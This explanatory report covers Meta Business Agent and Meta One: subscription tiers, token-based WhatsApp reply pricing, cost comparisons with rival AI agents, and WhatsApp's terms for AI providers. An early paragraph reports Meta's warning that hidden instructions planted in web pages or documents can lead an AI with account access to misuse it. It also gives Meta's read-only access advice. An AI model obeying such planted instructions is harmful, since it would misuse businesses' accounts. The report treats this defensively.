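The reports also don't mention the new tool writing skills or FAQs for Meta Business Agent. A separate 360dialog tool lets an AI assistant draft them from a company's website and add them to the agent. Businesses can also use an older Meta tool alongside the new one to search the documentation and find errors. Meta released the older tool in June and renamed it in August, according to *Announcing Meta Social Technologies MCP* (Lieberman, 2026).

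A business that already offers its order system to AI models through the Model Context Protocol can't yet use the protocol to connect that system to Meta's agent, and has to define a connector instead. 360dialog reports that Meta plans to let businesses use the protocol for this.

An outside AI with access to a business's account can also do damage. In its June documentation for tools of this kind, Meta (2026) warned that hidden instructions in a web page or document might lead the AI to misuse its access. Meta advised businesses to give the AI read-only access unless it needs to make changes, and not to let any AI that handles untrusted material make changes. That advice is hard to follow fully here, because creating an account or editing a template is a change, and an AI that drafts templates may well read web pages first.

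## How do small businesses and creators pay through Meta One?

A small business that wants more replies from its agent buys a Meta One plan, which costs between $14.99 and $499 a month in the United States. Every plan for businesses also includes a verified badge, and the more expensive ones add links, extra visibility on Facebook and access to Meta's support staff. Meta's description doesn't list how many agent replies any plan includes, so an owner can't work out in advance what a reply will cost.

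### What Meta launched in May 2026

Meta One was not originally a way to pay for the agent. Gleit announced Meta's new subscriptions on Instagram on 27 May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Begins Rollout of Subscription Plans for Apps and AI*. Three of them began rolling out worldwide: Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus at $3.99 a month each, and WhatsApp Plus at $2.99. They give ordinary users extras such as custom app icons and more pinned chats.

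Meta One itself was still a test. Gleit wrote that Meta eventually saw it as "the one place that brings our subscriptions together". Meta tried out four plans under the name:

| Plan | Monthly price | Intended for | First test countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | $7.99 | Frequent users of Meta AI | Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia |
| Premium | $19.99 | The heaviest users of Meta AI | Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia |
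| Essential | $14.99 | Businesses and creators | Saudi Arabia, Morocco, Thailand, Bangladesh and possibly others |
| Advanced | $49.99 | Businesses and creators | The same as for Essential |

iAfrica reported that tests of the business and creator plans were due to begin that same week, and tests of the personal plans in June. The personal plans gave subscribers more use of Meta AI's existing features for images, videos and longer reasoning. The Next Web pointed out that Meta One Premium cost almost exactly as much as ChatGPT Plus, and that Meta One Plus cost less than half as much.

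Meta One's Essential plan came with a badge, protection against impersonators and a better page of links. The Advanced plan added a place in other people's Facebook feeds and a higher position in search results. BGR's *Here's What You Actually Get For Your Money With A Meta One* describes both plans without mentioning agent replies, which fits with Helen Ma's remark that week that Meta would sell AI agents later.

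By August, Meta was telling subscribers they could get more AI replies in Messenger, according to screenshots that Social Media Today reported on. Meta had therefore added the agent to a subscription it already sold for other reasons.

### The line-up since September

Meta launched Meta One in full on 15 September, with more than 50 features, according to Reuters' *Meta launches subscriptions with enhanced AI features* (2026). It renamed the Plus plan Core and kept the price at $7.99. It also added two plans above Advanced: Expert, from $149 a month, and Max, from $499. La Prensa Libre's *Meta One* (2026) lists the Advanced, Expert and Max prices as starting prices, so some buyers may pay more.

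Prices differ a good deal between countries. The Indian prices below come from The New Indian Express' *Meta introduces 'Meta One' unified subscription model across apps* (2026), and those for the United Arab Emirates from The News International's *Meta launches new subscription with enhanced AI features and premium tools* (2026).

| Plan | United States | India | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
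| Core | $7.99 | ₹549 | Dhs 22.90 |
| Premium | $19.99 | ₹1,950 | Dhs 76.99 |
| Essential | $14.99 | ₹639 | Dhs 46.99 |
| Max | From $499 | ₹20,990 | Dhs 1,199 |

Max costs about $326 in the United Arab Emirates at the dirham's fixed exchange rate, a third less than in the United States. The discount is larger in India, where Essential costs about $7 at 90 rupees to the dollar, less than half the US price.

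Meta doesn't discount the personal Premium plan in the same way. Premium costs a third more than Essential in the United States, but three times as much as Essential in India. This is possibly because Premium mostly offers images and videos, which cost Meta about the same to generate in either country. A badge costs Meta very little, so Meta can charge what local shops can pay. But Essential includes AI too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

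It isn't entirely clear where businesses can subscribe. CNN Indonesia's *Layanan Berlangganan Meta One Rilis di Indonesia, Intip Harga Paketnya* (2026) described Meta One as available globally, including in Indonesia. Meta has a notice on its help page that Meta One is "in limited testing", but further down it describes the plans as becoming available globally. The notice is probably left over from the summer.

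Meta is still introducing the plans gradually, and what it offers depends on the region, app and account, according to *Meta One and Paid AI Advisors* (Satish M, 2026). An owner who can't find Meta One may have to wait. Meta also refuses some categories of profiles and Pages without naming them, and bars government bodies and politicians from using the paid benefits.

### What each plan contains

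Each of the four plans for businesses and creators includes everything in the cheaper ones. Meta's list has dozens of items, and these are the ones most likely to matter to a shop like Rosa's:

| | Essential | Advanced | Expert | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US price a month | $14.99 | From $49.99 | From $149 | From $499 |
| Agent replies | "More" | "Even more" | "Expanded" | "Maximum" |
| Verified badge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
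| Reach in feeds and search | No extra | Chance to appear in Facebook's Feed; easier to find in search | As Advanced | As Advanced |
| Links in Instagram posts a month | None | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Links in reels a month | None | 4 on Instagram, 8 on Facebook | 8 on Instagram, 20 on Facebook | 12 on Instagram, unlimited on Facebook |
| Chats with human support | None listed | 1 a month | 5 a month | Unlimited |
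| Other people with access to the Instagram account | None listed | 4 | 8 | 30 |
| WhatsApp message credits | None | 500 | 1,250 | 5,000 |

Essential also gives a business a page of up to 20 links that it can put in its Instagram profile. Links in posts are a separate benefit. If Rosa posts a photo of her new boots on Instagram, a link in the post lets Ana go straight to the shop's website without looking for the link in the profile. Even on Max, Rosa could add links to only 12 posts and 12 reels a month.

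The message credits are for Business Broadcasts, which let a business message many WhatsApp customers at once. Meta doesn't say on the page how many messages a credit covers. Advanced and Max both give about ten credits per dollar of the subscription, and Expert gives slightly more than eight, so Expert is the worst deal for a shop that mainly wants to send broadcasts.

Advanced also lets a business compare its Instagram performance with that of up to ten competitors, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches Meta One for Business add-on packages*. The business can schedule Instagram stories up to 30 days ahead and posts up to a year ahead, and connect six devices to its WhatsApp account.

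Max costs ten times as much as Advanced and gives a business ten times the credits, three times the links in Instagram posts, and as much human support as it needs. The business can also protect up to 50 accounts from impersonators and speak to a Meta adviser about its content every six months. Few single shops need 50 protected accounts, so the plan seems to be for chains and agencies. The rest of the price must cover agent replies, unless Meta sees no need to give its biggest customers a discount.

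### How many replies does a plan include?

Meta states how many links, credits, devices and chats with its own staff a plan includes, but not how many agent replies. It says only that Advanced includes more replies than Essential, and Max the most. Meta also doesn't say how it measures use of the agent, so a short answer about opening hours might use as much of the allowance as a long exchange about boots, or much less.

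Suppose Rosa's customers ask 600 questions a month. If Essential covered 500 replies and Advanced 2,000, she would need Advanced. If Essential covered 1,000, Advanced would cost her an extra $35 a month for replies she didn't use. Without the real limits, she can't choose between the two plans or compare Meta's price with that of another company's chatbot or an employee's evening shift. A larger business, which pays by the token, can at least estimate the cost of a reply.

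Rosa's best option is probably to start without a plan and buy the cheapest one if the agent reaches a limit. Meta shows subscribers the available benefits before they pay, so she may find out more at sign-up. The figures in Meta Business Suite help only a little, because they count conversations, and one conversation can contain many replies.

Meta describes the extra replies in the Essential, Advanced and Max plans as replies on WhatsApp Business, but those in the Expert plan as replies on Messenger. This may be a mistake. If it is accurate, a shop that upgrades from Advanced to Expert pays about $100 more a month and gets no more replies on WhatsApp. The August offer of more AI replies in Messenger makes it a little more likely that the description is accurate. A shop whose customers all use WhatsApp should ask which app the extra replies cover before it buys Expert.

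Meta gives more detail about the limits on its personal plans. A free user who reaches the daily limit for AI features can try again later, but a subscriber who uses up the paid allowance has to wait until the next billing month. Unused allowance doesn't carry over, and a person's linked profiles share one allowance.

Meta doesn't say whether these rules also apply to agent replies. If they do, a shop could run out of replies in the third week of December, when it has the most customers, and have to upgrade or answer by hand until January. Replies left unused in November wouldn't carry over.

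### What creators get for the same price

Creators pay the same prices as businesses but get more image and video generation instead of agent replies. Meta again describes the amounts only in terms such as "more" and "even more".

Creators can also use the Creator assistant on Facebook, an AI that tells them how their posts are performing, who is watching and how they could earn more. Unlike Meta Business Agent, it talks only to the creator. Every eligible creator can start using it for free, and a Meta One plan allows more use.

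Meta's list doesn't explain which benefit goes to someone who is both a small business and a creator. A potter who sells mugs through Instagram messages might want videos of the mugs and an agent to answer questions about them. Meta may choose her benefit based on her account type. Even if she gets both, the extra agent replies are for WhatsApp or Messenger, so they wouldn't help with her Instagram messages.

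Most of the tools for gaining an audience work only on Facebook. On Facebook, Advanced gives creators a chance to appear in the Feed, a more visible follow button on reels, and automatic invitations to people who react to a post. Creators whose audience is on Instagram get links, scheduling and statistics, but less direct help finding new followers. On both apps, creators can claim credit when others reuse their work, up to twice a month on Advanced and six times on Max.

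The plans include 3 to 30 terabytes of storage for projects in Edits, Meta's video-editing app. According to Satish M, Meta also plans a separate subscription called Edits Plus, with an assistant that suggests ideas and analyses Instagram statistics. In September, Meta promised more "agent skills" to help small businesses and creators with marketing and running a business. Neither Edits Plus nor the additional skills were available in late November.

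### From selling AI to selling customers

The personal Core plan costs $7.99 and includes Instagram Plus, Facebook Plus and WhatsApp Plus, which would cost $10.97 separately, along with more image and video generation. The personal Premium plan adds even more generation. TechRepublic's *Meta Adds Paid Subscription Tiers Across Facebook, Instagram, and WhatsApp* compared this kind of charge with how companies pay for cloud computing, where a small amount is free and heavy users pay for more.

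Subscribers to the plans for businesses and creators pay for AI capacity, but also for wider reach, protection against impersonators and help when something goes wrong. Rivals can't match these other services because they depend on Meta's control of its apps. For example, OpenAI could sell Rosa's a better chatbot, but it couldn't move the business's posts up in Facebook's Feed.

Including the agent in these plans could help Meta sell it to owners who would never look for an AI product. Someone who pays $14.99 for the badge also gets more agent replies without having to choose them separately. The number of subscribers will therefore be a poor measure of how many businesses wanted the agent.

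Owners can't avoid the higher prices by buying a personal plan for their business. Meta says Facebook Pages and Instagram business accounts can't subscribe to Core or Premium. They would gain little from either plan, since neither includes agent replies. Essential includes the extras from all three Plus subscriptions.

In September, Meta reported 15 million subscriptions and trials. The News International attributed them to Instagram Plus, Facebook Plus and WhatsApp Plus, while Reuters attributed them to Meta One. Satish M notes that Meta did not say which plans the total covered or separate paying customers from people on free trials. The Plus subscriptions probably account for most of the total, since they went on sale worldwide months before the business plans did, so the figure is not evidence that millions of businesses pay for the agent.

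### Meta Verified and WhatsApp Business Premium

Meta was already selling businesses a badge, protection and support through Meta Verified, its older subscription. When Meta announced the new plans in May, it said it would go on offering Meta Verified. The two overlap so much that Meta One looks like a successor, and the prices support this:

| Meta Verified for businesses | Monthly price | Meta One | Monthly price |
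|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $14.99 | Essential | $14.99 |
| Plus | $49.99 | Advanced | From $49.99 |
| Premium | $149.99 | Expert | From $149 |
| Max | $499.99 | Max | From $499 |

The Standard price comes from Graphed's *How Much is Meta Business Standard?*. The other three come from Meta, which used them in 2024. Meta appears to have kept its old price levels and added AI to them. A business that already paid for Meta Verified could therefore see the agent replies as a free addition, but one that wants only the replies has to pay for the badge too.

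Standard covered either one Facebook Page or one Instagram account, so a shop with both paid $29.98. Essential offers a badge on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp Business for "subscribed and verified profiles". That wording leaves unclear whether one payment covers all three, so Rosa should check before assuming Essential is the better deal.

Social Media Today estimated in August, from Meta's quarterly results, that about 35 million people and businesses might have signed up to Meta Verified, bringing in about $2 billion a year. That works out to less than $5 a month from each subscriber, only about a third of the standard American price. Lower prices abroad could explain part of the gap, but the estimate is rough.

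In June, Mehta said the WhatsApp Business Premium subscription would include the agent, but that subscription isn't on Meta's current list of Meta One plans. Metricool's *Meta Subscriptions* describes four tiers of Meta Verified on WhatsApp, one of them also named Premium. WhatsApp Business Premium was most likely a working name for paid WhatsApp Business app features that Meta later put into Meta One, though it may still exist as a separate offer in some countries.

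An owner looking for the agent could easily buy the wrong subscription because the names are so similar. Meta One Premium is a personal plan without agent replies, Meta Verified Premium is a badge subscription, and WhatsApp Business Premium may no longer be on sale. M. G. Siegler complained about the names in May, when there were fewer of them, in a post titled *Meta's Premium Branding Mess*.

Satish M points out that Meta has not presented Meta One as a paid version of its AI assistant for advertisers. A business that subscribes to Max for better advice on its ads would be disappointed.

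### What remains free

Nobody has to subscribe to use Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, and Meta says everyday use of Meta AI will also stay free. The WhatsApp Business app is still free to download, and a business can still answer customers by hand at no charge.

The agent also seems to have a free allowance of replies, since even the cheapest plan offers "more" of them. This would match the free start that Meta announced in June. Meta doesn't state in its list of plans how large the free allowance is or whether it will last. A small bakery might never need to pay if the allowance covers a few dozen questions a month, but an allowance of ten would make the free agent more like a trial.

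### Objections to paying for reach and support

Critics have objected less to the price of the AI than to Meta charging for things they think businesses should get for free. The Next Web noted that small businesses have complained for years that they can't reach a person at Meta when something goes wrong with their page, and that Meta now charges $49.99 a month "for the privilege". The plan allows only one chat a month, which is not much for an owner who has lost access to an account and needs to follow up.

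The complaint is fair, because many of these shops already pay Meta for ads. Rosa's may spend far more on Instagram ads than on a subscription, and Meta's description of the plans mentions no support in return for ad spending. Still, many companies give paying customers better support, and a shop that uses Facebook for free pays Meta nothing for help.

BGR raised the concern that if Meta shows subscribers' posts to more people, it might also show non-subscribers' posts to fewer people to push them into subscribing, though BGR said it was unclear whether Meta would do this. Some loss of reach for non-subscribers is hard to avoid even if Meta doesn't intend it, because people look at a limited number of posts a day, and each extra subscriber's post they see takes the place of another post. With few subscribers, nobody would notice, but if most shops in a town paid for Advanced, the ones that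 didn't would fall behind and the ones that did would gain little over each other.

It is also unclear how well the paid features work. Social Media Today noted that there is little data on whether automatic invitations bring in followers, although Facebook and LinkedIn have had them for some time. Satish M advises marketers to pay only for features that remove a bottleneck they can measure. That advice is sensible but hard to follow, because Meta promises a "chance" to appear in the Feed without saying how often this happens or how many people will see the post.

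Users were also angry when Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, promoted Meta One in September. Their response was damning, according to Combs (2026) in *Social media users hit back at Instagram's Adam Mosseri*.

Meta generally responds to complaints about charging by saying that the main functions of its apps remain free, and Gleit described the plans for businesses as "premium tools" for improving their presence and protecting their brands. This addresses the fear of having to pay to use Instagram at all, but not BGR's worry, because posting can stay free while fewer people see the posts. Meta could settle the matter by publishing how the reach of accounts without a subscription has changed since May.

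## What does a larger business pay for each reply?

A typical reply from Meta's agent costs a business on the WhatsApp Business Platform 4 or 5 cents. In Brazil, Meta estimates that a reply from another company's AI costs about twice as much if that AI is powerful, and about half as much if it is simple. The comparison varies by country, because Meta also charges for delivering replies that people or other companies' AI write. Small businesses that use the agent in the WhatsApp Business app pay through Meta One instead.

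### From free to paid in three months

When Meta opened the platform on 1 July 2026, a business could answer a customer's question for free, whether an employee, Meta's agent or another company's AI wrote the answer. By October, Meta charged for answers from all three.

| Type of reply | July 2026 | August and September | Since 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's agent | Free | Per token | Per token |
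| Service message | Free | Free | Per message, after 1,000 free ones a month on each phone number |
| Utility template sent in the customer service window | Free | Free | Per message |

Service messages had been free since November 2024, and utility templates sent in reply had been free since July 2025, so for two months Meta's own agent was the only one of the three that carried a charge. Service messages stay free for eligible government bodies and non-profits until the end of 2027. Developers of general-purpose assistants pay under separate rules.

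The August date doesn't fit Meta's schedule for price changes. Since September 2025, Meta has committed to changing prices only on the first day of a quarter. It also promises at least one month's notice of a new rate, three months' notice of an addition to its pricing model, and six months' notice of a new pricing model. The October charges fit these rules because Meta announced them on 1 July and published the rates by 1 September.

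Meta gives no reason in its pricing notes for starting token billing on 1 August. The closest thing to an explanation is Wati's description of July as a free window for building and testing agents. Meta may have regarded 1 July as the date of the new price and the free month as a trial. The News International's *Meta introduces new pricing plan for WhatsApp Business* (2026) reports that Meta wanted its prices to match the economics of generative AI, which explains why it bills by token but not why it starts on 1 August.

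Until 8 September, businesses could pay for the agent only through a credit line with Meta, which not every business could get, according to Meta. From 1 August until then, a business without a credit line could test the agent but not use it with all its customers. Meta now also accepts Visa and Mastercard.

A business needs a payment method for service messages too. If it hasn't added one, Meta delivers only the 1,000 free messages each month. If the agent hands Ana over to an employee after those run out, the employee's answers won't reach her.

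Meta bills the business directly for the agent, even if a partner firm manages the business's WhatsApp number. The partner therefore can't mark up the token price, but it bills separately for access and support, as 360dialog's *Who Bills You for Meta Business Agent Messages* explains.

### How Meta calculates the price

Meta adds up the tokens the model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output), and charges the same rate for both:

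**Cost of a reply = (input tokens + output tokens) × $2.00 ÷ 1,000,000**

Meta says a typical reply uses 20,000 to 25,000 tokens, which costs 4 to 5 cents. The price includes delivery and is the same in every country, with no volume discount or free allowance. For businesses that pay in another currency, Meta converts the dollar price at that day's exchange rate.

Meta doesn't charge for cached tokens. A cache stores the results of processing text that the model uses repeatedly, such as a shop's instructions, so the model doesn't have to process that text again for each reply.

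Meta applies only one charge to each message. If the agent recommends a pair of boots, Meta charges for the tokens but adds no fee for a service or marketing message. SleekFlow tells businesses in *Meta Business Agent pricing changes from 1 October 2026* that the token charge "stacks on top of" the new service charge, which is wrong for any single reply. A conversation can include both charges, but only if someone or something other than Meta's agent also replies.

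### Why a question about opening hours can use 20,000 tokens

The question "At what time do you open?" is about seven tokens long, and the answer might be twenty. Meta hasn't published what the rest of the tokens are used for, but the way the agent works suggests an explanation.

The model's input probably includes Meta's instructions and descriptions of the tools it can use, as well as the shop's own material and the chat so far. A skill can be up to 20,000 characters long, or about 5,000 tokens of English, so four skills of that length would come to 20,000 tokens. The agent may also call the model more than once for a single reply, for example to choose a tool and then to write an answer using the result. Each call would process much of the same text again.

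Meta's two sample conversations support this explanation:

| Conversation | Messages from the agent | Tokens per message | Total tokens | Cost at $2.00 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks when the shop opens | 4 | About 20,000 | About 80,000 | 16 cents |
| A customer needs help assembling a product | 10 | About 25,000 | About 250,000 | 50 cents |

Assembly instructions are presumably longer and harder to write than opening hours, but a message about assembly uses only a quarter more tokens. Most of the cost therefore seems to be overhead, which a business pays whatever the customer asks. The charge depends on how much text the model processes, and a customer may get little value from a lot of text, although Meta tells businesses that they pay "proportionally to the value delivered".

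Meta's estimate of 4 to 5 cents includes only the tokens it charges for, so the model may read more than 25,000 tokens per reply, with some coming from the cache at no charge. If the cache keeps text only briefly, as is common at other AI companies, a busy shop could pay less per reply than one that gets a question every few hours.

A business can shorten its skills and remove tools it doesn't need, but it can't shorten Meta's own instructions or choose a cheaper model. Meta's pricing calendar covers the rate per token but not the number of tokens a reply uses. If Meta changed the model and a typical reply began to use 30,000 tokens, the reply would cost 6 cents without any change in the official price. A business could notice the change, because Meta reports the tokens billed and the amount charged for each hour, day or month.

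### Five messages and five charges

The table shows what a business would pay in Meta's abandoned-cart example if the customer is in Brazil. It uses the rates that the software company Datacrazy lists for 1 October onward, and assumes the business has already used its 1,000 free service messages.

| Message | July | August | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder about the cart (marketing template) | 6.25 cents | 6.25 cents | 6.25 cents |
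| Agent answers a question about size | Free | 4–5 cents | 4–5 cents |
| Agent answers a question about colour | Free | 4–5 cents | 4–5 cents |
| Employee helps with the expired card (service message) | Free | Free | 0.68 cents |
| Order confirmation (utility template) | Free | Free | 0.68 cents |
| **Total** | **6.25 cents** | **14.25–16.25 cents** | **15.61–17.61 cents** |

The August change added 8 to 10 cents to the cost of this conversation, and the October change added less than 1.5 cents. The agent's two short answers now make up more than half the bill.

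The order confirmation can also be cheaper as a service message than as a utility template. Meta charges the same rate for both, but only service messages have a monthly free allowance. A shop with few chats could have an employee type "Your order is confirmed" without paying Meta anything. A very large business would pay less with the template, because Meta gives volume discounts on utility templates but not on service messages.

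### A Brazilian shop with 12,000 replies a month

A shop in Brazil might send 12,000 replies a month from one phone number, all within the customer service window. Meta estimates that AI from another company costs about 2 cents a reply for a simpler model and 9 cents for a more complex one. The shop would also pay Meta 0.68 cents to deliver each of the 11,000 replies beyond its free allowance, or $74.80 a month.

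| Who writes the replies | Cost of the AI | Delivery | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's agent | $480–$600 | Included | $480–$600 |
| Another company's simpler AI, at 2 cents | $240 | $74.80 | About $315 |
| Another company's more complex AI, at 9 cents | $1,080 | $74.80 | About $1,155 |
| Employees | None | $74.80 | About $75, plus wages |

To find the price at which another company's AI costs the same as Meta's agent, the shop subtracts delivery from the cost of Meta's agent and divides by the number of replies:

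- **If Meta's agent costs $480:** ($480 − $74.80) ÷ 12,000 = about 3.4 cents
- **If Meta's agent costs $600:** ($600 − $74.80) ÷ 12,000 = about 4.4 cents

Another company's AI is therefore cheaper than Meta's agent if it costs less than 3.4 cents a reply, and more expensive if it costs more than 4.4 cents. Between those prices, which is cheaper depends on how many tokens Meta's agent uses. In September, when delivery was still free, the break-even range was 4 to 5 cents, so the delivery charge that began in October made Meta's agent slightly more competitive on price.

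Meta's figure of 0.68 cents was the Brazilian rate for utility and authentication templates in July, before Meta had published any rate for service messages. The figure is still correct, because Brazil isn't among the countries whose rates Meta changed on 1 October, and Datacrazy lists 0.68 cents for service messages from that date. Gazeta do Povo's *Cobrança do WhatsApp Business muda em outubro; entenda* (2026) gives the price as R$0.035, so the shop in the example would pay R$385 for delivery.

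Gazeta do Povo also reports a lower price of R$0.0333 for businesses that send more than 250,000 messages a month. But Meta offers no volume discount on service messages. The newspaper probably took the figure from the discounts for utility templates, which have the same list price.

Each phone number has its own free allowance, so a chain with twelve branches would pay nothing for delivery if each branch sent 1,000 replies a month from its own number. In Brazil, the chain would save only about $75 a month compared with sending all the replies from one number, which is hardly enough to justify the trouble of running eleven more.

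### The same shop in other countries

Meta's agent costs the same in every country, but the cost of delivering a reply ranges from almost nothing to more than the agent itself. The next table shows what the shop's 12,000 replies would cost if its customers were in other countries, with the other company's AI still at 2 cents a reply. The rates for Peru and Kuwait come from Gupshup's *October 2026* (2026), a bulletin for firms that resell WhatsApp services. Those for Colombia and Germany come from FormBeep, a less reliable source, and date from April, but Meta hasn't announced a change in either country since.

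| Customers in | Delivery per reply | Delivery for 12,000 replies | Total with a 2-cent AI | Total with Meta's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 0.08 cents | $9 | $249 | $480–$600 |
| Brazil | 0.68 cents | $75 | $315 | $480–$600 |
| Peru | 3 cents | $330 | $570 | $480–$600 |
| Kuwait | 4.4 cents | $484 | $724 | $480–$600 |
| Germany | 5.5 cents | $605 | $845 | $480–$600 |

The simple AI costs about half as much as Meta's agent in Colombia, but at least $245 more in Germany. Even if another company gave its AI away, a German shop would pay $605 for delivery, slightly more than Meta's agent typically costs with delivery included. Meta sets the prices of both delivery and its agent, so it can make the agent cheaper than the alternatives without improving it.

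The same is true of replies by employees. In Germany, a shop pays 5.5 cents when an employee replies "yes", not counting wages. In India, Wati puts the cost of delivering a reply at ₹0.115, or about 0.13 cents at 90 rupees to the dollar. A reply from Meta's agent there costs more than 30 times as much as delivering one from an employee.

Wages matter more than delivery in most countries, though. If an employee writes 60 replies an hour and costs the shop $1.50 an hour, each reply costs 2.5 cents in wages, which is less than a reply from the agent. At $15 an hour, each reply costs 25 cents. This fits Zuckerberg's argument that AI would make selling by chat affordable in richer countries, but a shop in a low-wage country might save nothing by switching to the agent.

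### When a chat starts from an ad

When Ana writes to Rosa's from an ad, template and service messages are free during the free entry point window, but the agent's tokens are still charged. In the five-message example, the reminder, the employee's answer and the order confirmation would be free, and the shop would pay only 8 to 10 cents in total for the agent's two answers.

This removes the delivery cost for other companies' AI. If all 12,000 replies in the earlier example came within such windows, the simpler AI would cost $240 in Brazil instead of $315. In Germany its cost would fall from $845 to $240, making it much cheaper than Meta's agent. Which option is cheaper for a German shop could therefore depend on whether most of its customers come through ads or find it by themselves. The shop would still have to pay for any ads it runs.

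Ana gets the window only if she writes from WhatsApp on an Android phone or an iPhone, not from a computer. The window starts when the shop answers. Meta's *Business Platform Pricing* describes the earlier version, which lasted three days. Gupshup reports that the length now varies by business, so Rosa's can't assume it will get the full seven days.

Meta's wording also suggests that a reply from its own agent doesn't open the window, because the rule lists only marketing, utility, authentication and service messages as ones that do. Suppose Ana taps the ad on Monday morning, the agent answers her question about boots, and she doesn't write again. If Rosa's sends her a marketing template on Wednesday, it would pay the normal price, 6.25 cents in Brazil. If an employee had also written to her on Monday, that message would have been free and opened the window, and Wednesday's template might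 have been free too.

### Meta's estimates for other companies' AI

The result for the Brazilian shop depends heavily on the 2 and 9 cent figures, which are Meta's estimates of what its competitors cost. Meta says it based them on public information and benchmarks, but doesn't name the models or say how many tokens it assumed.

Meta compared its agent with both kinds of AI in pricing notes that it updated on 28 September. It estimated that 1,000 replies in Brazil would cost about $27 with the simpler kind, $97 with the more complex kind and $40 to $50 with its own agent. On its main price page, updated two days later, Meta compares its agent only with the more complex kind. A business that reads only that page would conclude that Meta's agent costs half as much as the alternative, and wouldn't learn that Meta estimated a lower cost for the simpler kind.

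Meta places its agent in the "higher-complexity" group, but a business can't check this without knowing which model runs the agent. If the agent's answers are closer in quality to those of the 2-cent AI, it is the expensive choice in Brazil.

The comparison also leaves out the free allowance. A business that sends 1,000 service messages a month from one number pays nothing for delivery, so the two alternatives would cost about $20 and $90 instead of $27 and $97. For 10,000 replies, the allowance would still save only about $7.

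If another company's AI used as many tokens as Meta's agent, 9 cents a reply would mean a price of $3.60 to $4.50 per million tokens, and 2 cents would mean $0.80 to $1.00. But another AI might need far fewer tokens, particularly if the business writes short instructions for it. The estimates give a rough range, and a shop that already uses another AI can use the figure on its own bill instead.

Some vendors have made the comparison harder to follow. For example, Wati's guide puts the cost of 10,000 replies from "human agent / simple third-party bot" at about $268. That is Meta's estimate for the simpler AI, and it includes 2 cents a reply for the AI. Replies from employees don't have that AI cost, so Meta would charge the business only about $61 for them, after the free allowance.

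### Paying for solved cases instead of tokens

Many businesses pay a customer-service company for each case its AI agent handles, rather than buying AI by the token. Fin, an AI agent from the software company Intercom, also answers customers on WhatsApp and costs $0.99 per outcome, according to Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent*. Intercom counts an outcome when a customer confirms that the problem is solved, when the customer doesn't ask for more help after Fin's answer, or when Fin completes a set procedure, even one that ends in a handoff to a person.

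Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, charges businesses $2 per conversation for its Agentforce agents or sells them credits at $500 per 100,000, according to its *Agentforce Pricing*. An action, such as answering a question or updating a customer's record, uses 20 credits, or 10 cents (Salesforce, 2025). Salesforce charges more credits if an action uses over 10,000 tokens, according to Jitendra Zaa's *Agentforce Credits Guide*. A typical reply from Meta's agent uses at least twice that many tokens.

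Suppose the Brazilian shop's 12,000 replies make up 3,000 conversations of four replies each, and the AI solves 2,000 of them:

| Agent | What the business pays for | Price | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Business Agent | Tokens | $2.00 per million | $480–$600 |
| Fin | Outcomes | $0.99 each | $1,980, or up to $2,970 if every conversation counts |
| Agentforce | Conversations | $2 each | $6,000 |
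| Agentforce | Actions | $0.10 each | $300 with one action per conversation, $1,200 with one per reply |

The figures for Fin and Agentforce exclude WhatsApp delivery charges and any subscription to their makers' other software. Intercom, for example, charges for each employee who uses its helpdesk, and lists messaging channels as a separate cost. But a business that buys Fin with the helpdesk also gets tools that Meta's agent doesn't include, so part of the price difference pays for those tools.

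Meta's agent is cheap in this example partly because the shop bears the cost of failure, paying for the 1,000 conversations the agent doesn't solve as well as the 2,000 it does. The cost per solved case is the cost of a conversation divided by the share of conversations the agent solves. Meta's sample conversation about opening hours costs 16 cents, so the agent would have to solve only about one in six to match Fin's price per solved case. The assembly conversation costs 50 cents, so the agent would have to solve about half.

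The price difference could be larger for sales leads. The software company Pluno reports that Fin charges $9.99 for each lead it qualifies. Meta's agent could exchange ten messages with a possible buyer for 50 cents, so it would be cheaper if at least about one in twenty such chats produced a qualified lead.

The companies disagree about what unit is fair to charge for. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom's head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, argued that the value of an agent "comes from the outcome, not the activity". Salesforce defends charging by the action, arguing that a flat $2 makes little sense when some jobs are much harder than others. It compares a lawyer's hourly rate with what a teenager gets for mowing a lawn. Salesforce may soon own both schemes, since Featurebase's *How Much Does Intercom's Fin AI Cost?*, a competitor's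 guide, refers to Salesforce's acquisition of Fin.

Each way of charging gives the seller a different incentive. Meta earns more when its agent takes ten messages to do what it could have done in four. Intercom earns nothing extra from a long conversation, but it can charge when a customer gives up and stops writing, because it counts silence as an outcome.

SleekFlow, which sells its own AI agent, advises businesses to track the cost per solved conversation. That is good advice, but it takes some work with Meta's agent. Meta reports tokens, charges and the number of chats waiting for an employee, but Rosa's can't tell from these whether Ana got her boots. To find out, the shop would have to read a sample of its chats or match them with its orders.

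## Can businesses use another company's AI on WhatsApp?

A shop can have another company's AI answer its customers on WhatsApp. But since 15 January 2026, Meta has barred general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, which people message with questions of any kind. Competition authorities in Italy, the EU, Brazil and Türkiye have ordered Meta to let these assistants back on WhatsApp. The orders don't change what a shop pays to use an agent other than Meta's.

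### What the January 2026 terms allow

The new terms applied to AI companies joining WhatsApp from October 2025 and to those already on it from 15 January 2026. The January version appears in a ruling by a commissioner at CADE, Brazil's competition authority (Gomes, 2026, *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner*). That version defines an "AI Provider" as a developer of AI technology, such as a language model or an assistant. An AI Provider may not use the WhatsApp Business Platform to offer that technology when it is the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality".

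The same clause lets a business hire an AI Provider to work for it. Rosa's can connect Intercom's agent, Fin, to its WhatsApp number because the shop is selling boots and the AI only helps to sell them. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2025) also understood the policy not to restrict customer support.

If Rosa's hires an outside AI company, the shop may not let that company train its models on data from the shop's WhatsApp chats, even in anonymous or aggregate form. The one exception is that the company may fine-tune, or further train, a model that only Rosa's uses. Meta can close the shop's account if it finds a breach, so Rosa should check what her contract with the AI company says about training.

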